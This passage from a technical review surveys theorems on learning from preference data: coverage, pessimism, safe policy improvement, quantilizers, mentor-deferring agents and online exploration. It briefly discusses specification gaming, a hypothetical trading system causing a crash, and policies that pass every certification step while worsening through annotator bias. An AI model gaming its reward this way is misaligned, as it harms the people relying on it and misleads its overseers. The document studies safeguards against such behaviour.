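Pessimism protects against noise in the estimate, but here every function in the class has the same error. Steier describes this as fitting the wrong function confidently.

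Such a mistake doesn't always lead to a worse choice. If the reward levelled off at 1 instead of falling, the algorithm would overestimate its chosen response by nearly 2 and still lose no reward. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) identifies a "robust region" of cases where a linear model is wrong and standard algorithms still learn to choose well. But those algorithms observe new rewards as they learn, and whether a problem falls in the region depends on the rewards of all the options, which someone with a fixed dataset can't check.

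Even a model that is nearly right everywhere may not be good enough for choosing the best option. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) studies rewards that differ from a linear function of d features by at most ε on every option. The learner chooses which options to test and sees the exact reward of each. After a number of tests roughly proportional to d, it can find an option within about 2ε(1 + √(2d)) of the best. If ε = 0.01, that gap is 0.30 for 100 features and 1.8 for 4,096, which is useless if rewards run from 0 to 1. For some sets of 4,096 features, getting within 2ε takes more than 10⁵⁵ tests. The difficulty arises because the learner has to be right about an option it picked itself. Predicting rewards for options drawn from the same distribution as the data is much easier, and with enough data the average error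 stays near ε however many features there are.

Linear rewards are a common assumption in this literature, made in both *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* and *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025). *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) gives the usual defence, that developers often freeze a pretrained network and train only a light final layer on the preference data. This makes the fitted reward linear in the features, but it does not make the true reward linear. Latham and Moharrami make the same point and add that the error from this mismatch need not shrink with more data.

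Developers don't always freeze the features, either. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that training could continue to change the features in InstructGPT, the early OpenAI system on which they model their set-up. They extend their estimation bound to nonlinear rewards, but the extended bound contains an error term that does not vanish as n grows, and they leave open how to remove it.

### Assuming less

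*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021), which concerns pretrial risk assessments of defendants, uses weaker assumptions, such as a limit on how fast outcomes can change. If that limit is 1 in the thoroughness example, the data implies only that a response with thoroughness 3 is worth between −1 and 3. This range includes the true value, and a pessimistic learner sensibly stays at thoroughness 1.

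The drawback is that such a learner never has a reason to choose an unseen response over the best one in the data, even when the unseen response is better. Its lower bound for an unseen response is the reward of some response in the data, minus an allowance for the distance between them, so the bound can't exceed the best reward already seen.

Additive models allow a little more. They treat the reward as a sum of functions, one for each feature, which need not be linear. If the data compares responses that are correct but unclear, clear but wrong, and neither correct nor clear, an additive model can estimate the reward of a response that is both, even if π_ref never gives one. Without a further assumption, it can't guarantee that a response more correct than any in the data is better still. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) points out more generally that data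 does not determine a function outside the range it covers, and derives its bounds by assuming that the function behaves no more extremely there than inside the range.

### Where pessimism fails and learning succeeds

Methods other than pessimism can also exploit structure. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) ask which classes of reward functions are learnable from π_ref's labelled responses. In their setting, every response is either good or bad, the true reward belongs to a known class, and π_ref gives a good response with probability at least γ on essentially every prompt. The learner trains on batches of π_ref's responses, each marked good or bad. It then receives a fresh batch for a new prompt and must pick a good response from it. If γ = 0.1, a batch of 37 contains at least one good response about 98% of the time.

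A pessimistic learner, which accepts only responses that are good under every remaining possibility, succeeds in one of their examples. Each prompt's possible responses are numbered, and those up to some cutoff are good. The cutoff varies between prompts without any pattern, so the training data doesn't help find it for a new prompt. But if the batch of responses contains any good one, the lowest-numbered response in it must be good, so the learner picks that one.

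It fails in another example, where each prompt has two possible responses, A and B. On every prompt except one, A is good and B may be good or bad. On the exceptional prompt the roles are reversed, and the learner doesn't know which prompt that is. On a new prompt, either response could be bad, so a pessimistic learner rates both at 0 and has no basis for choosing. Yet always choosing A goes wrong on at most one prompt. The training data will probably include that prompt if it is common, and the mistake hardly matters if it is rare.

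Hanneke and colleagues' own method learns to tell which of two responses is good when the other is bad. It then compares every pair in the batch and returns the response with the most wins. If the method gets all of the good–bad pairs right, the winner must be good, because each good response beats all k bad ones in the batch, while a bad response can beat at most the other k − 1 bad ones. The method works whenever the class has a finite "alignment dimension", which is the largest number of response pairs for which the class allows every combination of winners. The dimension is 1 in the example with A and B. When it is infinite, no method works.

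Pessimism fails here because the learner applies it to each response separately. Zhu and colleagues' algorithm instead scores a whole policy by its worst-case average. A learner that did this, and knew how common each prompt was, would choose A, because under every remaining possibility that policy loses at most the probability of one unseen prompt. So the example doesn't undermine the earlier theorems, but it does show that a response can fail a pessimistic test even when the data is enough to learn to choose well.

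The result also does not extend beyond what π_ref can already produce, since the learner only selects from π_ref's samples. Hanneke and colleagues prove a bound in which the number of training prompts grows roughly as 1/γ², so reducing γ from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies that number by about 10,000. They leave open whether a better rate is possible and how to extend the theory from good-or-bad labels to comparisons.

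### What beyond-human responses would have to share with the data

Feature-based guarantees weaken step 3 for some beyond-human systems. Suppose a model writes longer proofs with fewer gaps than any mathematician can, and the proofs are good because of properties that people already weigh in ordinary proofs. A realistic number of comparisons might then be enough to certify the model, even if π_ref never writes anything like its proofs. But if the proofs are good for some reason that never distinguished two responses in the data, such comparisons cannot certify the model, however many are collected.

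The weights must also stay the same far from the data, where the usual reasons for expecting linearity are weakest. The paper on privacy-preserving RLHF considers only policies close to the reference policy, π_ref, on the grounds that RLHF typically refines a strong model and doesn't teach it entirely new capabilities. Close to π_ref, a linear model may be a good approximation for the same reason that a short stretch of a curve looks straight. A policy far better than π_ref may be well outside the range where that approximation holds. Developers can test the assumption by fitting the weights to weaker responses and checking their predictions on stronger ones, but only up to the strongest responses that people have compared.

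## Theorems about never doing worse than a baseline

A developer who doesn't want to rely on extrapolation can ask for a weaker promise. Safe policy improvement means finding a new policy π̂ that, with probability at least 1 − δ, is not worse than a trusted baseline policy π_b by more than a set margin ζ:

J(π̂) ≥ J(π_b) − ζ

As before, J is average true reward, and in RLHF the obvious baseline is π_ref. The guarantee compares the new policy only with the baseline, so the data doesn't have to cover the best possible policy. This matters for step 4 of the argument, because a system at least as good as a trusted one might count as aligned even if nobody can show that it matches a beyond-human comparator. The gains might also add up if each new policy can serve as the next baseline.

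The χPO bound already implies a guarantee of this kind, because π_ref has a coverage coefficient of 1. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) describes the same advantage of pessimism in a simpler setting, where a learner chooses among a few options. Taken literally, though, the χPO bound is too loose to be useful for a large network. Testing a finished policy on held-out data avoids that problem.

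### Testing one candidate

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, split the recorded data in two and proceed as follows:

1. Use a fifth of the data to choose a single candidate policy.
2. Use the rest to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's average reward.
3. Return the candidate if the bound is above a chosen level, such as the baseline's performance. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

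The bound in step 2 applies to one policy chosen without looking at the test data, so it does not depend on how many policies the network could represent. If training went badly, the candidate will probably fail the test. However training went, the chance of returning a policy below the chosen level is at most δ.

Coverage still matters because the test data comes from the baseline, so the algorithm has to use the reweighting method described earlier. With rewards between 0 and 1, the variance of a reweighted outcome can be as large as C. For C = 100 and 10,000 test outcomes, the standard error could be 0.1, and the candidate would need an estimated gain of about 0.16 to pass at the 95% level. For C = 10,000, the required gain would be about 1.6, which is more than the largest possible true gain of 1.

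Thomas and colleagues tried the method on a small grid, on advertising data from a large company, and on Mountain Car, a standard control problem. With the most rigorous of their three bounds, the method certified an improvement on Mountain Car after 900 recorded attempts. An incremental version with a bootstrap bound, which is only approximately valid, needed as few as 50. That version issued false certificates in less than 0.6% of trials on Mountain Car and in none in the other two domains, while the allowed rate was 5%.

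In advertising or medicine, running a bad policy does harm, so the test has to use old data. Developers of language models can usually show annotators the candidate's own responses before releasing anything. The test then needs no reweighting, and neither C nor the size of the network affects it. It can certify a policy whose responses π_ref would almost never give, as long as the annotators judge them correctly. This doesn't contradict Step 3 of the argument, which concerns a fixed dataset, because the test requires new comparisons, although they are of a very ordinary kind.

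### Copying the baseline where data is thin

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) builds the caution into training instead. Its method, SPIBB, counts how often each action appears in the data for each state. Where the count is below a threshold N, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. It gives the rest of the state's probability to the well-sampled action with the highest estimated value.

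Suppose the baseline takes actions A, B and C with probabilities 70%, 20% and 10%, and only C has fewer records than the threshold. If B looks better than A, the new policy takes B 90% of the time and C 10%. C's probability stays at 10% however good or bad its few records look.

The theorem gives the margin, with probability at least 1 − δ, as

ζ = (4V_max/(1 − γ)) · √((2/N) · log(2|X||A|2^|X|/δ)) − (estimated gain over the baseline)

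Here |X| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, V_max is the largest possible total reward, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts when it comes one step later. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, rearrange this to find the threshold that guarantees a given ζ before anyone knows the estimated gain:

N = (32V_max² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²)) · log(2|X||A|2^|X|/δ)

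For a five-by-five grid with four actions, V_max = 1, γ = 0.95, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 33 million records of every action the method may change. According to Wienhöft and colleagues, the bound is often too large for practical use, so practitioners treat N as a setting to tune. In their own analysis, the requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of the number itself.

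SPIBB performs better in experiments than its theorem guarantees. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 random datasets for each environment, and SPIBB did better than existing methods both on average and in its worst runs. A variant that can also reduce the probability of actions that are rare in the data was even safer in most of their experiments, although it has no guarantee.

Applying SPIBB directly to a language model would change nothing. Long responses almost never repeat word for word, so every count would be below the threshold and the new policy would be π_ref, which satisfies the guarantee trivially. Laroche and colleagues' neural-network version uses estimated counts that can treat similar situations as the same, which again requires assuming that similar situations have similar value.

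*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) maximizes the worst-case gain over the baseline, whereas an ordinary pessimistic learner maximizes worst-case value. The resulting worst-case gain can't be negative, because the learner can always keep the baseline, which has a gain of 0. Suppose the baseline is worth 0.4 in one possible world and 0.9 in another, while an alternative is worth 0.5 in both. The paper's method keeps the baseline, while the ordinary pessimistic learner picks the alternative and does 0.4 worse than the baseline in the second world. Optimizing the paper's objective exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient general algorithm is known for it.

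### What a quantilizer trades for its guarantee

The guarantees so far cover average reward, but a policy can score well on average and still occasionally do something terrible that the reward does not measure. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer to address this problem. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

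A quantilizer samples from the top fraction q of a trusted base distribution, ranked by score. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the property that makes this safe: no output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. For any cost that is never negative, the expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times what it was under the base distribution, even if nobody anticipated that cost. With q = 0.01, the factor is 100, so if the base distribution causes a serious accident once in a million outputs, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000.

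To see what a smaller q gains, suppose scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and true performance is the score minus a hidden penalty that averages 0.01 under the base distribution.

| q | Average score | Largest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.1 | 1.65 |
| 0.03 | 2.27 | 0.33 | 1.93 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
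| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10 | −6.63 |

The guarantee is best near q = 0.03 and drops sharply as q shrinks further, because the possible loss grows in proportion to 1/q while the score rises slowly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves a similar limit for the related method of taking the best of N samples. When rewards follow a bell curve, the expected gain is at most √(2 log N) standard deviations, so going from 100 samples to 10,000 raises the limit only from 3.0 to 4.3.

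Taylor also proved that the guarantee can't be improved without further assumptions. For any other strategy that makes no output more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does, there is some hidden harm under which it does no better than the quantilizer's guarantee. Carey shows that the guarantee disappears if the hidden part of performance can take large positive values. A few outputs with large hidden benefits could then offset many harmful ones in the base distribution's average, and a quantilizer might pick only the harmful ones.

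His experiments only partly match the theory. He trained quantilizers on human demonstrations in three simulated tasks where the given score differed from the intended one. The quantilizers beat ordinary optimizers in all three tasks, but only the one with q = 0.01 in a hopping task clearly beat plain imitation of the demonstrations. In the pinball game, the one task where the guarantee applied, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

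Long tasks are another difficulty. A system that quantilizes each of 30 choices with q = 0.5 can make a particular sequence about a billion times as likely as it is under the baseline. If each choice has its own cost, unaffected by the others, the total expected cost at most doubles, but this bound doesn't cover plans that are harmful only as a whole. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* generalizes the result for independent costs and gives an efficient algorithm for tasks with finitely many states.

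A quantilizer's bound can cover accidents too rare for testing to detect. Testing would take about 300 million accident-free outputs to show, with 95% confidence, that a system's accident rate is below one in 100 million. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 is guaranteed to stay within that limit if its base distribution has an accident rate of one in ten billion. But the base rate is hard to know, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where trusted distributions are supposed to come from. People have long experience with human work, but a quantilizer over human work with q = 0.01 produces only something like the best 1% of it. A stronger model would make a more capable base, but nobody has a comparable record of its accidents.

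### An agent that defers to a mentor

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter replace the fixed baseline with a mentor, possibly a human, who can act on the agent's behalf. The agent has a large collection of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards, and it updates their probabilities as evidence arrives. At each step it does the following:

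1. It takes the most probable world-models until their combined probability exceeds β.
2. It scores each plan by the lowest expected reward that any of these models gives it, and selects the plan with the highest score.
3. It draws a world-model and a model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well the mentor would do. If the result beats the plan's score by more than a random positive amount, or if the plan's score is 0, the mentor acts instead.

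If the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the agent's models, the agent's policy becomes at least as good as the mentor's in the limit, and the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. Cohen and Hutter give no bound on how long this takes. They note that bounds on total loss are impossible in general environments, since a single early mistake may be irreversible.

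Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. The probability that the agent ever causes such an event E for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / w_E

where w_E is the initial probability of one particular world-model. In that model everything happens as in the real world until E occurs, and from then on the reward is zero for ever. As long as E hasn't happened, no observation can count against this model without counting equally against the true one. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore always includes it, and so gives a score of 0 to any plan that would cause E. Nobody has to describe E or even think of it, although a computer must be able to recognise it within certain limits on time and memory.

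The required β can be extremely close to 1. If w_E is one in a billion and the acceptable risk is 1%, then β must be at least 1 − 10⁻¹¹. An agent this pessimistic also considers many other models that predict bad outcomes, including some in which harmless actions lead to disaster. Every plan may then score 0, so the agent always defers to the mentor. Rohin Shah raises this objection in a comment on the forum post introducing *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, and Cohen says there that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never become particularly superhuman. This doesn't contradict the theorem that deferring fades away, because the theorem holds only in the limit, and that could take longer than anyone could tolerate. The agent also requires far too much computation to run.

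Another of their results reintroduces a limit similar to coverage. As β approaches 1, the probability that the agent never takes an action the mentor would never take also approaches 1. The agent can still improve on the mentor, as a quantilizer does, by choosing better among the actions the mentor already takes. Suppose the mentor picks heads or tails with equal probability, and heads gives a reward of 1 while tails gives ½. For any β, the agent picks heads more than half the time in the long run.

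### Conformal guarantees

Conformal prediction also uses held-out data, but to put a reliable margin around a prediction. *LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to preference training. The method trains a first policy on some of the comparisons and uses that policy to predict people's choices on held-out ones. Each held-out choice gets a surprise score, which is higher when the policy gave that choice a lower probability. For a new pair of responses, the method keeps every outcome whose surprise score is no higher than a threshold. With 999 held-out comparisons and a target error of 10%, the threshold is the 900th smallest held-out score.

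If the new comparison comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The kept outcomes therefore include the person's actual choice with probability at least 90%. This holds for any network and any pattern of preferences.

However, the guarantee applies to average accuracy over comparisons. If one pair in ten is hard, the method could be right on 95% of easy pairs and 45% of hard ones and still reach 90% overall. Pairs that include beyond-human responses are likely to be among the hard ones. The guarantee also doesn't extend to responses from the newly trained policy, since they come from a different source.

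Statements about reward also depend on the Bradley–Terry formula. Liu and colleagues infer that, with suitable settings, when only one outcome remains, people prefer that response at least two-thirds of the time. Their range for the reward difference then contains the true value for at least 70% of new pairs. If people's choice probabilities differ from the formula's by five percentage points on average, the guaranteed share falls to 55%.

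They then train a policy against the worst case within these ranges and bound how far its KL-penalized reward can fall below that of any comparator. The bound includes a coefficient for how well the comparisons cover the best policy under that penalty, so the guarantee still depends on coverage even with conformal prediction. They also prove that the ranges can cause a bias that remains however many unlabelled examples the training uses. In their main experiment, the method matched 66.6% of pairwise preferences, compared with 66.5% for DPO.

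### Whether certified steps add up

Thomas and colleagues also run a repeated version of their algorithm, named Daedalus, which uses each certified policy to collect more data. With 200 attempts on Mountain Car, a single round of improvement reached about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a repeated version reached between 0.7 and 0.86 because its data came from increasingly good policies.

The risk of error also accumulates over repeated steps. If each of 100 steps has a 1% chance of a false certificate, and the steps are independent, there is a 63% chance of at least one. Without independence, only the union bound applies. It adds the probabilities, which here gives 100% and so guarantees nothing. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* originally put the limit at 2δ for any number of steps, where δ is the limit for one step. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”,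 ICML 2015*, corrects this to kδ for k steps and leaves open whether the somewhat lower limit for independent steps applies.

Stricter tests fix this with a fairly modest increase in data. Allowing each of the 100 steps a 0.01% chance of error keeps the total at 1%, but each test then needs about 2.6 times as much data for the same margin. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) makes the same adjustment when it tests several candidates, dividing δ by the number of tests.

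The margin ζ is a bigger problem. A hundred steps that each allow a loss of 0.01 together allow a loss of 1, the whole range of the reward. So a gain has to be certified at each step, and *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) raises the required level from round to round. Detecting a gain of size g takes data in proportion to 1/g², and reaching a fixed total gain takes a number of steps in proportion to 1/g. The total data therefore grows as 1/g³, so halving g multiplies it by eight.

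Each step also needs fresh data. Once a developer has used test results to choose the next candidate, the same test data will tend to flatter that candidate. Daedalus therefore discards its test set after each success. Thomas and colleagues in fact recommend a version that keeps it, because they expect the bias to be small and the larger test set to help more. (If each test reveals only pass or fail, there is also a rigorous way to reuse the data: set the threshold strictly enough to allow for every candidate that any sequence of results could lead to. For 100 tests this takes a set about eight times as large as a single fresh one.)

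Adjusting the threshold can't make up for poor coverage. Taking small steps doesn't improve the original data's coverage either. If each of ten steps doubles the frequency of a rare kind of response, the last policy gives it 1,024 times as often as π_ref, and the data covers that policy no better than if training had reached it in one jump. *Proximal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains in many small steps on one fixed dataset and proves a lower bound on improvement, but the bound applies to how well the policy fits the recorded preferences, not to its true reward. Collecting fresh responses from each new policy keeps the ratio between successive policies' frequencies at 2, and 30 such steps are enough to reach behavior that π_ref shows once in a billion samples. But a quantilizer's protection weakens with each round. Ten rounds with q = 0.5, each starting from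 the previous round's output, allow up to 1,024 times the original expected harm, and new tests can't restore a bound on accidents too rare to measure.

With preference data, the guarantee also depends on what each test certifies. Suppose policy A gives responses worth 2, 4 or 9 equally often, B gives 1, 6 or 8, and C gives 3, 5 or 7, and people always choose the better response. Then A beats B, C beats A, and B beats C, each in five out of nine comparisons. A developer who starts with B and accepts every policy that wins most comparisons against the current one could return to B after three certified steps. Comparing every candidate with the original π_ref prevents such cycles, but once candidates nearly always beat π_ref, the comparisons no longer show which candidate is better. Certifying average reward avoids both problems, though it requires scores or a model such as Bradley–Terry.

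These theorems don't limit how far a series of real gains can go. But if annotators slightly favour something harmful, every step can pass its test while making the policy worse. For example, if each of a hundred steps raised judged quality by 0.01 and lowered true quality by 0.005, every step would be certified, and the final policy's true quality would be 0.5 lower than the starting policy's.

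## Theorems about collecting new comparisons during training

The coverage of preference data depends on π_ref only because π_ref generated the responses that people compared. In online learning, developers collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses, so coverage changes as the policy changes, and the argument's assumption that the data is fixed no longer holds. How much this helps depends on how many comparisons are needed and whether the model ever produces the responses that most need comparing.

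### How far training moves a model

In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) prove a guarantee for pessimistic learning from fixed data, then explain why they don't expect it to help much with language models. They cite an earlier experiment in which the average ratio of the trained policy's probabilities to the starting policy's passed e^25, or about 7 × 10^10, during RLHF. With a coefficient C that large, the rough formula n ≈ C/ε² gives about seven trillion comparisons for a shortfall of 0.1.

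They also measured a KL divergence of 456.4 between two Gemma models of different sizes, one of which had supplied the responses for training the other. A KL divergence of K, averaged over a policy's own responses, implies a coverage coefficient of at least e^K, which is about 10^198 for K = 456.4.

These figures count every exact text as a separate response, so they probably overstate the problem. A 250-token answer reaches a ratio of e^25 if each token is, on average, only about 10% more likely than before. Coverage measured by features could be far better. Still, Ye and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to learn the best policy from a dataset collected in advance, which is why they collect new comparisons during training.

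### Each batch makes the next one more informative

The simplest online method is on-policy DPO, which repeats ordinary DPO on fresh batches of the current policy's responses. It often beats offline DPO in practice. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, using a "coverage improvement principle".

In their setting, a vector of weights on known features determines each policy, and the target is the best policy under a KL penalty. The starting weights lie within a distance R of the target's. Let C(r) be the worst coefficient, measured by features, with which any policy within distance r of the target covers it. C(r) falls to 1 as r falls to 0. Training then goes as follows:

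1. The starting policy supplies a batch of n pairs, people compare them, and DPO fits new weights. The squared error of these weights is roughly R²·C(R)/n.
2. If n is large enough, the new weights are closer to the target than the old ones, at some distance r₁ below R. The new policy therefore covers the target with a coefficient of at most C(r₁), which is smaller than C(R).
3. The new policy supplies the next batch. Its squared error is roughly R²·C(r₁)/n, so the same number of comparisons gives a more accurate result.
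4. This continues until the coefficient is close to 1, when only the noise in people's choices limits the accuracy.

For example, C(r) can never exceed e^(2r). If it equals e^(2r) and the starting coefficient is 1,000, then R is about 3.45. Leaving out constants and logarithms, batches of 12,000 comparisons give these results:

| Batch | Coefficient of the policy that supplies it | Error in the weights afterwards |
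|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 0.085 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.034 |

By the same formula, a learner that took all 36,000 comparisons from the starting policy would have an error of 0.58.

Kim and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any offline learner needs at least on the order of C/ε² comparisons to get the weights within ε of the target. For on-policy learning, the part of the requirement that depends on coverage is only C·ln(1/ε). For C = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, those formulas give 10 million and about 4,600 comparisons.

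The second figure leaves out the roughly R²/ε² comparisons that on-policy DPO also needs, however good the coverage is, because people's choices are noisy. With R = 3.45 and ε = 0.01, that comes to about 120,000, so on-policy learning reduces the number of comparisons by a factor closer to 80 than to 2,000. Roughly, offline learning needs the number of comparisons required by poor coverage multiplied by the number required for precision, while on-policy learning needs only the larger of the two. Kim and colleagues suggest on these grounds that developers may do best to collect most of their comparisons early, when coverage is bad, and late, when they want precision.

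The result rests on several assumptions:

- People's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula.
- The true reward is a weighted sum of the known features, so the target is among the policies the learner considers.
- The target policy's own responses vary in every feature.
- Coverage improves reasonably smoothly as the policy approaches the target.
- Each batch contains at least about C comparisons.
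- The feedback is exact, meaning that the probabilities behind people's choices come from the true reward r*.

The theorem's constants are also large. For a network with 4,096 features, they multiply the batch size by at least 5 × 10^10. The theorem explains well why fresh data helps, but a developer could hardly use it to decide how many comparisons to buy.

The batch-size condition matters most for beyond-human systems. If the target has a coefficient of 10⁹, the first batch needs about a billion comparisons before the improvement begins. On-policy sampling makes learning much faster once the model sometimes does the right thing, but it provides no special way to find that behaviour.

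### Searching for responses the model rarely gives

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, show that plain on-policy sampling can do badly even with only two responses, if π_ref almost never gives the better one. Online DPO compares responses sampled from its current policy, so it may keep comparing the worse response with itself. With constant probability, every policy it trains in the first ½·e^(1/(8β)) rounds is at least 1/8 below the best, where β is the strength of the KL penalty. For β = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds.

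Their remedy, exploratory preference optimization (XPO), uses optimism, the reverse of pessimism. An optimistic learner scores each option by the highest value consistent with the data. If the option is that good, the learner has found something valuable, and if not, it has learned something new about the option.

In the earlier example of two worlds, the known option is worth 0.6 and the unseen one is worth either 0.9 or 0.1. A pessimistic learner never tries the unseen option, but an optimistic learner does. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people prefer the unseen option to the known one 57% of the time if it is worth 0.9 and 38% of the time if it is worth 0.1. About 70 comparisons are enough to tell the two worlds apart with 95% confidence.

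XPO implements this with a one-line change to online DPO. Each round, it compares one response from the current policy with one from π_ref. It then minimizes the DPO loss plus a small multiple of the log-probabilities the new policy assigns to the π_ref responses. The extra term shifts probability from responses that π_ref usually generates to ones it rarely generates. The DPO loss shifts it back where the comparisons show that the usual responses are better.

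XPO's guarantee resembles χPO's, but it compares against the best policy under the KL penalty, however poorly π_ref covers that policy. Coverability replaces C in the bound. It measures how well the best possible sampling distribution, which need not resemble π_ref, could cover every policy the network can represent. With two possible responses, coverability is at most 2, because sampling each with equal probability covers both. This limit holds even if π_ref gives the better response only once in a million samples, which makes C a million.

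Coverability can be large. If the network could represent every policy over N unrelated responses, coverability would equal N, and the learner would have to try them all. XPO therefore depends on responses sharing structure, as in the theorems about features. When the reward is a weighted sum of d features, XPO needs about d²/ε² reward labels. With ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels for 10 features and about 1.7 billion for 4,096 features.

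The factor e^(2R_max) also appears in XPO's bound. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that later methods avoid it by optimizing preference regret, which measures the shortfall by preferences instead of by reward. Preference regret is easier to minimize in one respect, because it barely changes when a large lead in reward grows larger.

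New comparisons can also help when preferences form a cycle. In the earlier example with responses a, b, c and d, no amount of data could identify a minimax winner, because π_ref never gave d. Ye and colleagues' online algorithm trains a second policy to produce the responses the learner is most uncertain about. They cannot compute this second policy for a large network, so they substitute the best of several samples. The algorithm's guarantee holds against every rival policy, but it leaves out responses that π_ref can't give, so π_ref would have to give d some probability, however small. The number of rounds the algorithm needs depends on how often the learner can still be very uncertain about a new response after seeing the earlier ones.

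Iteration without added exploration isn't enough here either. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) construct a case in which a standard iterative method with β = 0.01 has at least a 95% chance of making no substantial progress in its first 900 million samples. Their method adds a policy that searches for rivals in poorly covered parts of the problem, and the amount of data it needs does not grow exponentially as β shrinks.

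### Coverage returns as a computing cost

XPO's guarantee does not bound computation time. The extra term makes the training objective non-convex, and Xie and colleagues expect it to become harder to optimize as β shrinks. Kim and colleagues' method has a similar trade-off. It draws half its responses from a specially designed distribution and needs only two rounds, with no dependence on coverage, but designing that distribution requires solving an optimization over all possible responses to every prompt.

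Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that some cost of this kind is unavoidable. They count labels and samples separately. The learner can label only responses that it has drawn from the model, either from π_ref or from any policy in the trained family. In the worst case, unless it labels a sizeable share of all possible responses, the number of samples it must draw is at least on the order of

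min{C_cov, exp(R_max/β)}

Here C_cov is the largest ratio, over all prompts and responses, between the probability under the best KL-penalized policy and the probability under π_ref. The exponential term is the cap that the KL penalty puts on this ratio. (The formal version has a smaller exponent and needs a large number of features, about 1/β³.)

In the proof, only one response is good, and the learner doesn't know which. The learner can find it by searching through the possible weights, which takes exponentially long when there are many features, or by sampling until the response turns up, which takes about C_cov samples. More informative labels on the other responses wouldn't help the learner find it sooner.

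Even so, getting coverage from more samples is much cheaper than getting it from more labels. At 500 tokens each, 7 × 10^10 responses come to about 36 trillion tokens. If generating a million tokens costs ten cents, that is $3.6 million. Having people label that many pairs at a dollar each would cost about $70 billion. With a coefficient of 10^198, the difference in price doesn't matter, because neither would be affordable.

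Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few labels and whose computing cost grows with C_cov no faster than a polynomial. It has two phases:

1. It draws many pairs from π_ref and asks for labels only when the two responses differ in a way that the labelled pairs don't yet cover. The number of labels stays bounded however many pairs it draws.
2. It fits a reward model and samples responses that the model scores highly, ignoring the score wherever the labelled pairs say too little about it. It gets each such response by drawing repeatedly from π_ref and rejecting most of the draws. It then has the response labelled and refits the model.

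With 10 features, rewards up to 1, and β and ε both 0.1, the bound is about 10,000 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms. The corresponding number of samples is 10^10 times C_cov, so the algorithm is still far from practical. Even after training, the policy needs a number of draws roughly proportional to C_cov for each answer.

Another of their theorems says that methods such as XPO, which draw every response they label from a policy in the trained family, cannot be efficient in both labels and computing time. But its proof assumes a randomized form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm that uses no randomness, which refutes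 the randomized form too.

It is therefore an open question again whether XPO-like methods can run efficiently, but the refutation doesn't supply a fast way to run them. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory. The lower bound on samples doesn't depend on the hypothesis, so it still stands.

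That bound can be much too pessimistic for tasks with many steps. Foster and colleagues prove that a version of SpannerSampling that explores step by step depends on token-level coverage, the largest ratio of the best policy's next-token probability to π_ref's, given the same preceding text. In the earlier task with 30 two-way choices, this ratio is only 2, although C is about 10⁹.

Offline data almost never contains a long correct beginning, but an online learner can return to a promising partial answer and try different continuations. Each step can be longer than a token, such as a lemma in a proof. The theorem requires the best policy to have a simple form at every step, and a reward with a simple form doesn't guarantee this. Foster and colleagues regard the result as a proof of concept because its other resource requirements are much higher than SpannerSampling's.

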